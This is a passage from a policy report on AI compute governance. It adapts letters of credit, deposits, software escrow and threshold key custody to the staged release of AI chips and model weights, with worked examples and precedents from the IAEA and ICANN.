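A tenant can also change a model's behaviour without changing the main weights, either by loading an adapter, the kind of small additional file that Li and colleagues protected in their experiment, or by writing new standing instructions. A statement that covers only the main weights will still match after either change. The evaluator should therefore also hash the adapters, the instructions and the software that runs the model.

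Compressing a model also changes its hash. Schnabl and colleagues' system can sign a statement that one file is a compressed version of another, so that a test of the compressed model can serve as evidence about the original. But in their own results, the compressed model scored 51.4% on general knowledge and the original scored 58.9%, a gap they attribute to the compression and to a difference in how much text each model could take in. If the tenant plans to release the original, the evaluator should test the original.

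### Whether existing equipment is enough

Cankaya argues that verification can't wait for a new generation of chips, and that the traffic system can, in principle, use parts already on sale, so companies could add it to existing data centres in weeks or months. The design also doesn't need chips that both sides trust, which nuclear arms-control researchers have tried to make for three decades with little success. But Cankaya calls the paper a working draft, asks experts to find its mistakes, and lists basic unresolved questions, such as how to install and power the taps securely.

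Baker and colleagues are more cautious. Drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, they describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They agree that some taps and sensors could be added to existing hardware, although the strongest taps would need redesigned equipment. But they expect that states could get round all three technical methods until research has progressed substantially. The other three methods, which depend on people, could provide some assurance with little preparation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly concludes that the methods best suited to treaties mostly still need research, and that those available now are of limited use for treaties.

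The two sides disagree more about the remaining work than about the equipment. Cankaya sees mostly engineering and testing, while Baker and colleagues see unsolved research problems. The more cautious view, that of Baker and colleagues, has better support for now because nobody has tried to defeat a complete system. Rival governments shouldn't rely on such a system until someone has tried to defeat it.

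Verification is easier for the seller, because the tenant has fewer resources than a government and wants to keep its supplier. The seller could already require a signed safety test run on protected hardware. It could also try recomputation with a willing tenant, but the two must agree on this before training starts, because a tenant that didn't save its checkpoints and fix the order of its data during training can't produce that evidence afterwards.

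## Adapting letters of credit and guarantees

A chip seller can ask the operator for ownership reports, inspection certificates, timed replies and signed test results. Someone has to decide whether the documents are good enough, and someone has to bear the loss if one is false. Merchants deal with much the same problem through letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a seller once the seller presents the documents listed in the letter.

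### From contract to payment

Suppose the operator wants to buy 800 more H100s at $25,000 each, or $20 million altogether, from a seller it has never dealt with. The seller doesn't want to ship before it has the money, and the operator doesn't want to pay before the seller ships. With a letter of credit, the sale would go like this:

1. The two companies agree in the sales contract that a bank will pay by letter of credit.
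2. The operator (the applicant, in banking terms) asks its bank to issue the letter. The letter gives an amount, an expiry date and a list of documents, such as an invoice, a transport document and an inspection certificate.
3. A bank in the seller's country checks that the letter appears authentic and passes it on. If the seller doesn't trust the operator's bank, a second bank can add its own promise to pay, called a confirmation.
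4. The seller (the beneficiary) ships the chips, collects the documents and presents them to a bank.
5. The bank compares the documents with the letter and pays if they comply.
6. The operator repays its bank and receives the documents.

### The rules banks follow

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) has standardised the customs around letters of credit since 1933, according to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025). Its current rules, the *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), usually called UCP 600, apply to any letter whose text adopts them.

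Under UCP 600, the bank's promise to pay is independent of the sale contract. The bank has to pay against complying documents even if the operator complains that the chips are faulty or that the seller broke another term. The operator can't cancel the letter unless the bank and the seller agree. It can sue the seller afterwards, but the seller will already have the money.

Banks can make such a firm promise because they examine documents rather than goods. A bank clerk couldn't tell whether an H100 works, and UCP 600 doesn't require it. The bank isn't responsible if a document that looks right turns out to be forged. It also ignores any condition for which the letter names no document, such as a bare requirement that "the chips remain in Norway".

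The documents must comply on their face, so the examiner reads them against the letter of credit, the rules and normal banking practice without investigating whether they are true. Details needn't be identical from one document to the next, but they mustn't conflict. For example, an invoice can give a different street address for the operator as long as it is in the same country. The ICC's *Reducing discrepancy rates under Documentary Credits* (2022) points out that UCP 600 doesn't use the term "strict compliance", although many people in the trade believe that is the standard.

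Each bank has at most five banking days after the day of presentation to refuse the documents. If the seller presents them on a Monday, the bank has until the following Monday, assuming no holidays. To refuse, it must send a single notice listing every discrepancy it relies on, and it can't add more later. If it misses the deadline, it can no longer claim that the documents don't comply. The bank may also ask the buyer to waive the discrepancies, and a buyer who wants the goods anyway can agree.

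### When the documents are fraudulent

Courts allow a fraud exception to the rule that banks pay on documents alone, because otherwise a seller could ship crates of rubbish and collect the full price. The leading case is *Sztejn v J Henry Schroder Banking Corporation* (1941), from the Supreme Court of New York County, a trial court despite its name.

Chester Sztejn and a partner had agreed to buy bristles from Transea Traders, a company in Lucknow, India, and Schroder had issued the letter of credit. According to Sztejn, Transea loaded fifty crates of cow hair and rubbish onto a ship, obtained documents describing the cargo as bristles, and sent them to Schroder through the Chartered Bank. Sztejn asked the court to stop the payment. Chartered replied that banks are concerned only with documents, and that these complied with the letter of credit.

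The judge refused to dismiss Sztejn's case. He agreed that banks shouldn't get drawn into arguments about the quality of goods, but he thought it was different if the seller had deliberately shipped no bristles at all and the bank knew this before paying and didn't want to pay. He did not find that Transea had cheated anyone, because at that stage the court had to assume that Sztejn's allegations were true. He also said Chartered could have insisted on payment if it had been a "holder in due course", which broadly means someone who buys the claim in good faith without knowing about the fraud.

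Under the general rule on fraud, the bank may refuse to pay, or a court may stop it from paying, unless the person demanding payment belongs to a protected class (Gao 2001, *The Identity of the Fraudulent Party Under the Fraud Rule*). Courts disagree about how serious the fraud must be. *A Comparative Analysis of the Standard of Fraud Required* (Gao and Buckley 2003) describes a New York case in which the court held that a bank had to pay for newsprint even if it knew the paper was weaker than the contract required. In a later case, another New York court stopped payment for stereo receivers that performed well below their specifications, after the buyer alleged that the seller had known this before signing. Some judges and commentators would reserve the exception for outrageous conduct.

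That caution makes sense for payments, because merchants rely on them and a buyer can sue to get its money back. A diverted chip is much harder to recover. A seller that borrowed these rules for chips should let the examiner suspend a release on credible evidence of forgery, without waiting for a court to find fraud. It should also drop the protection for innocent third parties, because nobody would have vetted a company that bought the operator's right to the chips in good faith. UCP 600 already makes letters non-transferable unless they specifically state otherwise, and a chip seller could forbid transfers altogether.

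### How often documents fail

The ICC estimated in 2022 that banks refuse 65% to 80% of documents on first presentation. ICC Academy's *11 questions that will help you master documentary credits* gives 65% to 75%. These are rough figures, and the ICC acknowledged in 2010 that the industry had no comprehensive statistics on trade finance. A seller whose documents are refused may still get its money, but later and with extra bank fees.

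Common faults include missed deadlines, missing documents and conflicting data. Some letters are so badly drafted that the seller can hardly comply. Banks also cause some refusals. According to an ICC commentary, examiners tend to call anything they can a discrepancy, because they fear losing their jobs or their bank's right to reimbursement if they miss one. The ICC also reports complaints that some banks have come to depend on discrepancy fees for revenue. An examiner of chip releases should therefore charge the same fee whether it approves or refuses.

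In a dispute the ICC published, a copper seller's inspection certificate was dated later than the bill of lading, the carrier's receipt for the cargo. The seller rejected the claim that this made the certificate discrepant. A chip seller can avoid such a dispute by specifying in advance which document must be dated first.

Software could do some of the examining, but so far it isn't reliable enough to work alone. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *From Letter-of-Credit Requirements to Executable Specifications*, tested several systems on 345 real cases containing 4,871 requirements, an average of 14 per case for just two documents. Their best system correctly checked 82% of the requirements it could be scored on, against 54% for an AI agent with tools. The systems worked from data people had already checked, so they would probably do worse on scanned documents.

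The same tests showed that accuracy can be misleading. A rule that accepted every presentation got more final decisions right than any of the real systems. Similarly, an examiner who approved every chip order would have an excellent record as long as nearly all customers were honest. The seller should therefore test examiners by occasionally giving them documents with known faults.

### Reversing the roles

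An ordinary letter of credit would protect the seller and the operator from each other, but it wouldn't show that the operator is a suitable owner for the chips. To show that, the operator would have to present documents to an examiner, who would then release the chips.

| | Ordinary letter of credit | Conditional release of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants the conditions | Buyer | Seller, partly because of export law |
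| Who presents documents | Seller | Buyer |
| What the documents should show | That the seller shipped the right goods | That the buyer, its tenants and its sites qualify |
| Who examines them | Bank | Neutral examiner |
| What the examiner releases | Money | Chips or computing capacity |
| Who loses if a document is false | Mainly the buyer | The seller, and the public if someone misuses the chips |

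Payment still goes from buyer to seller. The operator could present its documents to get a batch of chips, and the seller could then present shipping documents under an ordinary letter of credit to get paid for that batch.

A bank can promise to pay because it has money, but an examiner has no chips to release. Its approval is useful only if the seller has bound itself to ship when the examiner approves, or has placed the chips with a custodian. Cloud capacity is simpler because the provider can raise a customer's quota as soon as the approval arrives.

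Nobody seems to have published a proposal to release chips, computing capacity or weights in this way, though several come close. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* treats letters of credit as a model for trust in commerce between AI agents. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes contracts for such agents in which software releases money from escrow, without anyone's approval, once the agent proves that it has met the goal, and refunds the money if the deadline comes first. The nearest proposal for chips is *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), in which a regulator would confirm that an owner was entitled to its chips and then issue the licences the chips need to run. rebuilding.tech also proposes conditional exports, but its conditions concern the chip's security features, and customers wouldn't present documents or pay deposits.

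### A release in four stages

The following hypothetical schedule adapts the bankers' method to the operator's order for 800 more H100s. Its quantities and time limits are invented.

| Stage | Chips released | Documents the operator presents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Auditor's report on who owns the operator and each tenant, at most 30 days old; inspector's certificate listing the 800 existing chips |
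| 2 | 200 | Receiving report for the first 100 new chips; report showing a timely signed reply from each of them |
| 3 | 200 | The same two reports for the next 200 chips; inspector's certificate that all 300 new chips are installed and working |
| 4 | 300 | The same two reports for the next 200 chips; auditor's comparison of tenants' bills with the capacity of 1,300 H100s; new ownership report |

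The stage 3 certificate covers whether the chips work because non-working equipment can fool an inspector. Avellar describes a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men had already shipped the real servers to China, and that inspectors were shown non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

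The schedule shouldn't adopt UCP 600 unchanged. If it required a certificate from "an independent inspector", a bank would accept one from anyone except the beneficiary. The beneficiary here would be the operator, so the operator's sister company could sign. If the schedule required "a security report" without specifying the author or the contents, the bank would accept any document that seemed to serve that purpose. UCP 600 also lets an address vary within a country, which is far too loose for a certificate about where chips are. The seller should name the acceptable firms, list the chips by identifier and give the exact address of each site.

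Suppose the operator presents its stage 3 documents on a Monday, and the inspector's certificate lists a chip whose identifier ends in 4718. The seller's packing list doesn't include that chip, but it includes one ending in 4781, which is missing from the certificate. The documents conflict, so the examiner can't approve the release. On Wednesday it sends the operator a notice that identifies both entries and asks for a corrected certificate.

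The operator can't correct the certificate, because the inspector signed it. The inspector requests a remote attestation from the chip, confirms that the identifier ends in 4781, and signs a new certificate. The operator presents this on Friday, the examiner approves it the following Monday, and the seller ships 200 chips. The mistake has delayed the shipment by a week. If the inspector had found a different chip in the rack, or none, the examiner would have suspended the release and told the seller.

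In an ordinary letter of credit, the buyer can waive a discrepancy in the documents, which is reasonable because the buyer bears most of the risk. In a conditional chip release, the equivalent party is the seller, which wants the sale and would bear only part of the harm if the chips went to a smuggler. The seller should be able to waive a misspelt company name, but not missing evidence about location or ownership.

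In trade, 70% of presentations reportedly fail on the first attempt. If the same rate applied here and failures were independent, the chance of getting through all four stages without a refusal would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. At that rate, the operator should expect about three refusals and allow time for them. Under UCP 600, if a seller misses the period for one instalment, the letter is no longer available for that instalment or any later one. A chip seller could allow one 30-day extension per stage before applying the same rule.

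### Security against a broken promise

Staging gives the operator a reason to comply until stage 4. Once the last 300 chips have arrived, the seller can only refuse future orders. A patient smuggler would comply until the last delivery and then move all 800 chips.

A standby letter of credit can provide some security after that. The bank pays when a party breaks a promise, rather than when the seller performs, as it would under an ordinary letter. A demand guarantee works in much the same way. With either, the beneficiary usually only has to present a demand and a signed statement that the other party has defaulted.

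Gao and Buckley give the example of a company that leased a luxury hotel in Switzerland. Its bank promised to pay the landlord if it received a signed statement that the tenant had missed a rent payment. When the landlord presented the statement, the tenant asked a court to stop the bank from paying, claiming that no rent was due. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania refused because the lease allowed the landlord to demand payment this way.

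For the chips, the operator would be the applicant and the seller the beneficiary, as in an ordinary letter of credit. The seller could demand payment by stating that the operator had moved chips without permission or refused an inspection. But an honest operator would then depend on the seller not to make a false statement. The operator should insist that the seller also present a certificate from a named inspector, even though this would slow payment.

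The guarantee also has to last past the next inspection. If it expired in June and the inspection were in July, the operator could move the chips in between without losing anything. Under UCP 600, a bank that closes during a war, strike or disaster won't pay on a letter of credit that expired during the closure.

The guaranteed amount can change over time. Gao and Buckley describe an American company that guaranteed the return of a down payment from Iran's Ministry of War. The company's liability fell as it completed the work. The operator's guarantee could fall as the chips age and lose resale value.

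If the operator later sells some chips legally, the parties need to know whose guarantee covers them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody in which the latest recorded holder is responsible if a chip is diverted. Under that approach, the original seller could release part of the operator's guarantee once the new owner provides its own.

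### How large the deposit must be

Suppose a smuggler would pay twice what the 800 chips cost, so the operator would gain $20 million by diverting them. If the seller detected the plan, it would stop the sale, and the operator would gain nothing and lose its deposit. The seller estimates a 25% chance of detecting diversion.

On average, the operator would gain 0.75 × $20 million = $15 million from trying. It would also lose a quarter of the deposit on average. For diversion to be a bad bet, a quarter of the deposit has to be more than $15 million, so the deposit must exceed $60 million. With a gain *G* and a detection chance *p*, the general rule is:

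deposit > *G* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

*EigenAI* (2026) uses the same inequality for a system in which companies that run AI models put up a stake and lose it if a recheck shows they returned a false answer. But its payoff graph uses a simpler formula, *G* ÷ *p*, which would make the operator's deposit $80 million. That formula is right if the cheat keeps its gain even when caught. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), which describes a network of strangers running AI jobs on their own graphics cards, makes that assumption to be safe. A chip seller should probably do the same, because it may not discover the diversion until the smuggler has paid.

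| Chance of detection | Minimum deposit if a caught cheat gains nothing | Minimum deposit if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $180 million | $200 million |
| 25% | $60 million | $80 million |
| 50% | $20 million | $40 million |
| 75% | $6.7 million | $26.7 million |
| 90% | $2.2 million | $22.2 million |

A $60 million deposit on a $20 million order is a heavy burden for an honest operator. If a bank charged 2% a year for the guarantee, the operator would pay $1.2 million a year. A 1% chance that the seller would wrongly claim the deposit would cost the operator another $600,000 on average. Better detection would probably provide the same deterrence more cheaply. Raising the chance of detection from 25% to 50% would cut the minimum deposit by $40 million.

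The operator also doesn't need to provide the whole amount at once. At a 25% chance of detection, each $25,000 of possible gain requires a $75,000 deposit. The guarantee would be $7.5 million for the first 100 chips, rising to $22.5 million at stage 2, $37.5 million at stage 3 and $60 million at stage 4. It has to cover every chip delivered so far, because the operator could still divert the early ones.

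*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* uses a worker's unpaid earnings as security instead of a large deposit. A new worker has little to lose, so the network checks its jobs often at first and less often as its unpaid earnings build up. A worker that cheats and returns under a new name starts again from zero. The operator could similarly check new tenants often and those who have prepaid several months' rent less often.

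The operator could also require a deposit from a tenant that wants to prove how it trained a model, on the same terms as in *OVIG* (2026). There, a company that trains a model for someone else loses its deposit if an auditor recomputes random parts of the run and rejects them. If they pass, the company gets its deposit back and is paid its fee.

These calculations assume that the customer cares about money and that the seller knows how likely it is to detect a violation. If the seller thinks the chance is 25% and it is actually 10%, a $60 million deposit is a third of what it should be. A government that wants the chips for its army may value them at far more than the resale price and treat the deposit as part of the cost.

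A deposit would be more effective against a smuggler's shell company, which would need a bank to guarantee $60 million on its behalf. The bank would have to pay if the company disappeared, so it would want to know who was behind it. The seller would then have a second check on the buyer, made by a party with its own money at risk, unless the smuggler deposited the whole sum in cash.

### What works for chips

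The five-day limit and the single notice are worth copying because an honest operator would know when to expect an answer and exactly what to fix. But the penalty for missing the deadline needs to change. A bank that is late has to treat the documents as complying. If the same rule applied to chips, a missed deadline could release 300 of them to a smuggler. A late examiner should instead pay the operator compensation while the chips stay where they are. It should also be allowed to raise a serious discrepancy that it missed the first time.

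Neutral examiners would also help, because the seller and the operator both want the sale to go ahead. The two companies would have to agree on an examiner themselves, since the Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't accredit auditors yet.

An American exporter can't rely on documents alone, as banks can under a letter of credit. Avellar explains that under the bureau's guidance, warning signs create a duty to investigate, and an exporter can't deliberately avoid learning the facts. If a journalist reported that the operator was reselling chips to China, the seller couldn't ship the next batch just because the examiner had approved the paperwork. The contract has to let the seller withhold shipment in such cases, since obeying the law could otherwise put the seller in breach.

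Document checks are also weak against a capable adversary. Avellar rates checks of export paperwork as low in effectiveness because companies can forge documents or hide behind complicated ownership. Avellar expects these checks to work only against people of low to moderate sophistication.

Staged release does not work for plaintext weights. The operator can run 100 chips while it waits for the next 200, but part of a model is of little use, and once the last part arrives, the developer has nothing left to withhold.

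The biggest difference from trade is that a payment may not make up for the harm. A buyer who receives rubbish instead of bristles is roughly back where it started after a refund. If someone uses diverted chips to develop a weapon, paying the chip seller $60 million does nothing for the victims. Paying a public fund instead might still fall far short, because the formula bases the deposit on what the operator could gain, and the harm to the public could be many times larger. A seller therefore shouldn't accept a large deposit as a reason to supply a customer that has failed the other checks.

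## Holding weights and keys in escrow

Attested release protects the developer but creates a new risk for the operator. If the developer goes bankrupt or its key broker shuts down, the operator loses the model within about a day, and its tenants lose a service they have paid for. Escrow can reduce this risk by having a neutral party hold what the operator would need to keep running the model and hand it over when an agreed event occurs. Software customers have long protected themselves this way.

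### How source-code escrow works

A software customer usually gets a program in a form that computers can run but people can't easily read or change. The developer keeps the readable version, the source code, because anyone who has it can copy the product. But if the developer goes out of business, its customers can't repair the program without that code.

SourceFile's *SourceFlex Software Escrow Agreement* (2000), a contract with an internet domain company, follows the usual steps:

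1. The developer gives the escrow agent a sealed parcel containing the source code and instructions for turning it into a working program. It sends updates within 30 days of each new version.
2. The agent runs some standard tests and reports the results. The customer can order a full technical check at its own expense.
3. A trigger event occurs. For example, the developer stops doing business normally, or proves unable or unwilling to fix defects.
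4. The customer notifies the agent in writing, and the agent sends the developer a copy.
5. The developer has 30 days to object by stating that the event didn't happen or that it has put the problem right.
6. If the developer doesn't object, the agent gives the customer a copy of the code. If it does, the agent keeps the parcel until the two companies give joint instructions, or until five business days after it receives a court order or an arbitrator's final decision.

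The escrow agent doesn't decide whether the customer or the developer is right. Escode's *IDG research* interviews a lawyer who worked with the escrow agent Iron Mountain, and who says customers sometimes expect the agent to do so. If the agent can't reach the developer, it releases the code to the customer by default. This makes sense for ordinary software because a bankrupt developer may have nobody left to respond.

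An escrow arrangement can fail because of unpaid fees. SourceFile could end the agreement 30 days after warning about an overdue bill, and a failing developer is likely to stop paying bills just when its customer needs the code. SCL's *Investing in business continuity* (2003), a legal guide, therefore recommends that customers insist on a right to pay the agent themselves. According to the guide, suppliers typically want few trigger events and a right to challenge any release. Customers typically want many trigger events, sometimes including a fall in the supplier's cash balance below a set amount, and challenges allowed only on reasonable grounds.

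### How often customers get the code, and whether it works

Releases are rare. NCC Group, a British escrow agent, put its releases in 2008 at "no more than about 50 a year" from 8,000 agreements, according to Out-Law News (2010). That is at most about 0.6% a year, or 6% over a ten-year licence. Releases rose by 150% in 2009, during the recession, to about 125 if the 2008 figure was 50. Escode's *Please Release my Escrow* (2021) lists lack of support as the most common reason for release in 2018, ahead of bankruptcy.

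Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, argued that customers may not need escrow, partly because releases are so infrequent. But people also buy insurance against rare events, and a customer can use the threat of release to get better service without ever obtaining the code.

The evidence on deposits is more worrying. Escode's *Escrow verification services FAQ* reports that more than 76% of the deposits sent to Iron Mountain for analysis were incomplete. The figure comes from a company that sells verification, and it covers only deposits sent for analysis. A missing file also doesn't always make a deposit useless, because a good engineer might replace it. Still, Iron Mountain verified only about half of its deposits, and during releases it found that developers had often left out build instructions or third-party tools. Nobody seems to have published how many released deposits failed to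 work.

### What to deposit for a model

Escrow companies already sell a version of this for AI. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow* suggests adding a release trigger for cases where a vendor withdraws or replaces a model without the customer's agreement. The table adapts the software escrow steps to the hypothetical operator, which stores the encrypted weights on its own disks.

| Step | Source code | Closed model on the operator's servers |
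|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Code and build instructions | Model key, software image and the source code of that image |
| Check | Agent builds the program | A server starts the model with the deposited key |
| Trigger | Developer fails or stops supporting the program | Developer fails, stops issuing keys or withdraws the model early |
| Request | Customer writes to the agent | Operator writes to the custodians, and its servers attest |
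| Objection | Developer | Developer, or a licensing authority |
| Release | Permanent copy of the code | Key sealed to an attested server for a limited time |

Here the custodian needs to hold only the key, while the operator keeps the encrypted weights. The custodian can't run the model with the key alone, so a thief would have to steal the key from the custodian and the weights from the operator.

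The software image is easier to overlook. After a bankruptcy, nobody could approve security updates, so the operator would have to keep running ageing software. The contract should name a maintainer who can rebuild the image and propose new measurements. Someone else should have to approve each new measurement, because the maintainer could propose an image that exports the weights.

The deposit schedule should also change. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template*, written for cloud software, allows 20 business days for the first deposit and requires another copy after each new release. The operator should have the first deposit tested before any tenant depends on the model.

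### Testing a deposit without copying it

The operator can easily test the deposited key because it already runs the model from the same encrypted file. Once a year, it can start one server with that key instead of the developer's. If the model starts and answers a few agreed questions correctly, the key works. The custodian never sees the weights, and the operator never sees the key, provided the server's isolation holds.

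A customer that hasn't run the model yet needs a fuller test. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined put an Anthropic model and a private set of biology questions from the UK AI Safety Institute on the same isolated machine. Neither side saw the other's material, and the evaluation took less than two hours once the model and the questions were in place. The trial was a safety test, but a custodian could use the same arrangement to check whether a deposited model works.

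A custodian that stores the encrypted weights as a backup should also show periodically that it still has them. *Proof of retention*, an essay about preserving retired models, suggests short mathematical proofs that a stored file still matches a registered fingerprint. In one simple version, the verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks of the file, and its chance of detecting a loss is calculated the same way as for random checks on a training run.

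The essay acknowledges that someone could register and keep a file of zeros, so an auditor still has to link the fingerprint to a real model. It also argues, correctly, that having a developer prove it has kept its own file is safer than escrow, because nobody makes another copy. But this proof doesn't help an operator whose developer still has the file and refuses to provide the key.

### Splitting a key among five custodians

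A single custodian could steal the key, lose it or refuse to release it. In threshold custody, several custodians each hold a share of the key, and at least a set number of them must combine their shares to rebuild it. The usual method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a formula. In this small example, any three of five custodians can rebuild the key.

Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks two random numbers, 3 and 2, and writes the formula *y* = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*². It gives each of five custodians the value of *y* at a different *x* from 1 to 5. In order, these values are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The key is the value at *x* = 0, and any three custodians can find it by combining their values. For instance, the first three can calculate (3 × 12) − (3 × 21) + 34 = 7.

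Two custodians can't recover the key, because for every possible key there is a curve of this kind that passes through their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so a share's size reveals nothing about the key.

The contract should say "any three of the five" in words, because cryptographers use the notation (5, 3) in two ways. In *NOMAI* (2026), the second number is the highest power in the formula, so a (5, 3) scheme would need four shares. In IACR (2025), an abstract on the website of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the second number is the number of shares needed, so three would be enough.

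Now suppose each custodian has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. There are ten ways to choose three custodians from five, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five. The chance that at least three are compromised is therefore:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116, or 0.12%

If each custodian is unavailable 5% of the time, the chance of deadlock is the same, because the operator can't get the key when three or more are missing. Other thresholds lower one risk but raise the other.

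| Shares needed | Chance that thieves can rebuild the key | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

IACR set up its 2025 election so that decrypting the result required keys from all three trustees. One trustee lost his key, so nobody could decrypt the result, according to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Turner reports that the association decided to hold the vote again and require only two of the three keys. If a key share for escrowed weights were lost, an operator whose developer had gone out of business couldn't start again. A yearly rehearsal with every custodian would at least reveal a lost share while the developer could still replace it.

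The 0.12% figure also covers only one year. If thieves can keep stolen shares, each custodian's chance of losing one over ten years is about 40%, and the chance that thieves collect at least three rises to 32%. The custodians can prevent this by replacing their shares every year. They use a new random formula to make new shares of the same key, without rebuilding the key, and destroy the old shares. Old and new shares can't be combined, so a thief has to get three in the same year. This lowers the ten-year risk to a little over 1%.

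Each custodian should independently check the operator's server and send its key share encrypted for that server. If the custodians instead rebuilt the key in one of their own offices, whoever did so would have the whole key.

### When several custodians fail together

Custodians are rarely as independent as the calculation assumes. Suppose all five use the same software to store their shares, and there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw exposes all the shares at once. The total risk rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Adding a sixth and seventh custodian with the same software would hardly reduce it, because most of the risk comes from the shared flaw.

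Common ownership has a similar effect, and the market for escrow agents is small. TDR Capital (2026), a private equity firm, bought the escrow agent Escode from NCC Group in May 2026 and described it as one of "a small number" of credible large providers. Escode had more than 9,000 customers. NCC had earlier bought Iron Mountain's escrow business, so a customer using both companies for safety would have ended up with one. A threshold contract should require the parties to replace a custodian if another custodian buys it.

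If three of the five custodians are in one country, its government could order them to release the key or forbid them to. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* mentions a US export-control directive of June 2026 that targeted a single model, Anthropic's Fable 5, so an order forbidding release is plausible. Releasing the key takes three custodians, and so does blocking its release, so a limit of two per country protects against both risks. It makes sense to apply the same limit to custodians that share a software supplier or an owner. The limit doesn't stop governments from cooperating, and the developer and the operator still have to obey their own governments.

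A bigger weakness is that all five custodians would rely on the same remote attestation. Threshold custody protects against bad custodians, but a customer who forged one report could still get a share from each of them.

Other proposals split the model instead of the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a monitored data centre that performs one small but essential part of the computation, such as a single layer. The operator would never have the whole model, and the custodian could stop the model from running by refusing to compute that part. But the operator's servers would have to wait for a reply for every token, so a 20-millisecond round trip would normally limit a conversation to 50 tokens a second, before counting computing time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) spreads a model over many participants and keeps changing the pieces,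 so that pieces collected at different times don't form a working model. This resembles refreshing the shares of a key, but it requires all the participants to keep computing.

### Why two strangers need a third party

Custodians cost money and can fail, so the developer and the operator might prefer to swap payment for the key directly. In general, a direct swap can't guarantee a fair exchange, in which either both get what they were promised or neither does.

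Because messages arrive one at a time, one side in any exchange gets everything it needs first and can then stop. The operator can keep its money if the key comes first, or the developer can keep the key if the payment does. Adding more messages only changes when someone can cheat. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner formally proved this in 1999.

Two parties can come close to a fair exchange without a third party. If they are exchanging secret keys, they could reveal them one bit at a time, so that whoever stopped early would be only one bit ahead. But a company with 800 H100s could guess the remaining bits much faster than a company with a laptop, and the method doesn't work for an ordinary bank payment. A blockchain can hold a payment until the key appears, but then the network running the blockchain acts as the third party.

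The third party doesn't have to handle every exchange, though. In 1997 N. Asokan, Matthias Schunter and Michael Waidner described "optimistic" protocols, which call on it only when something goes wrong. For the operator, a version could work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the model key so that only the custodians can open it. It sends the result to the operator with a proof that it contains the key the custodians tested.
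2. The operator checks the proof and pays.
3. The developer sends the key to the operator's attested server, and the exchange is over.
4. If the key doesn't arrive on time, the operator sends the custodians the encrypted copy and evidence of payment. They open it for the attested server.
5. If the payment doesn't arrive, the developer asks the custodians to cancel, and they refuse any later request.

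The custodians have to agree on whether a cancellation or a request came first; otherwise, both sides could get a favourable answer. They must also not collude with the operator to open the encrypted copy before payment, which is another reason to require three custodians.

This makes the swap fair but not necessarily safe, because an unsuitable customer that paid on time would get the key as reliably as a suitable one. The checks on the customer therefore have to come before the swap.

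### Release on published criteria

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already holds a sensitive material for release on published terms. Its fuel bank in Kazakhstan stores up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for nuclear power stations. The agency's board approved the bank in 2010, and the uranium arrived in 2019. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that President Eisenhower had proposed an international "nuclear bank" in the 1950s.

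A country with a nuclear power station can ask for fuel if:

- exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply, and it can't buy fuel on the market or from another government;
- the agency's latest inspection findings show no diversion of declared nuclear material, and its board is not considering any problem with the country's inspections;
- the country has an agreement that opens all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection.

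The agency's director general decides whether the country qualifies, and the country pays in advance. A supplier therefore can't easily use a fuel cut-off as political pressure, and a country can learn the requirements before it needs help. The aim is to give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants, which could also make material for weapons.

Most of this would transfer well to the operator's contract, which could make release conditional on a failed supply, a clean inspection record and continuing access for inspectors, and could name the person who decides. But the bank had released no fuel in its first few years, so although it is a useful example of how to write criteria, it provides little evidence of how they work under pressure.

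Weights are also much riskier to release than reactor fuel. A reactor uses up its fuel, and a country would have to enrich it further to make a weapon, but anyone with readable weights can copy them indefinitely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that openly published weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". The comparison with the fuel bank holds only if the operator receives a key it can use only inside attested hardware.

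Internet domains offer a precedent that has been used more in practice. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, can move a failing domain such as ".wed" to a standby company. ICANN's *Emergency Back-end Registry Operator* lists three such companies, from Canada, China and the United Kingdom. Law Insider's *Emergency Thresholds* gives numerical triggers for the move, including four hours of downtime in a week for the service that lets browsers find a site, and 24 hours for the directory of domain owners.

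Clear numerical thresholds are easy to trigger on purpose. In 2017, the company behind the .wed internet domain was about to lose its technical supplier. Several people involved told the trade blog Domain Incite that the directory was then switched off deliberately to start the emergency transfer. This was sensible, because couples' wedding sites stayed online, and ICANN knew about it. But an operator could similarly block its own connection to the developer's broker and claim that the broker had failed. The custodians should test the broker from their own networks before accepting such a claim.

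ICANN also doesn't have to act when a domain crosses a limit. Domain Incite reports that another domain, .gdn, exceeded the directory limit in 2021, apparently not for the first time, and got only a warning. This discretion let ICANN avoid a needless takeover, but it makes the outcome harder for others to predict.

### Objections, appeals and disputes

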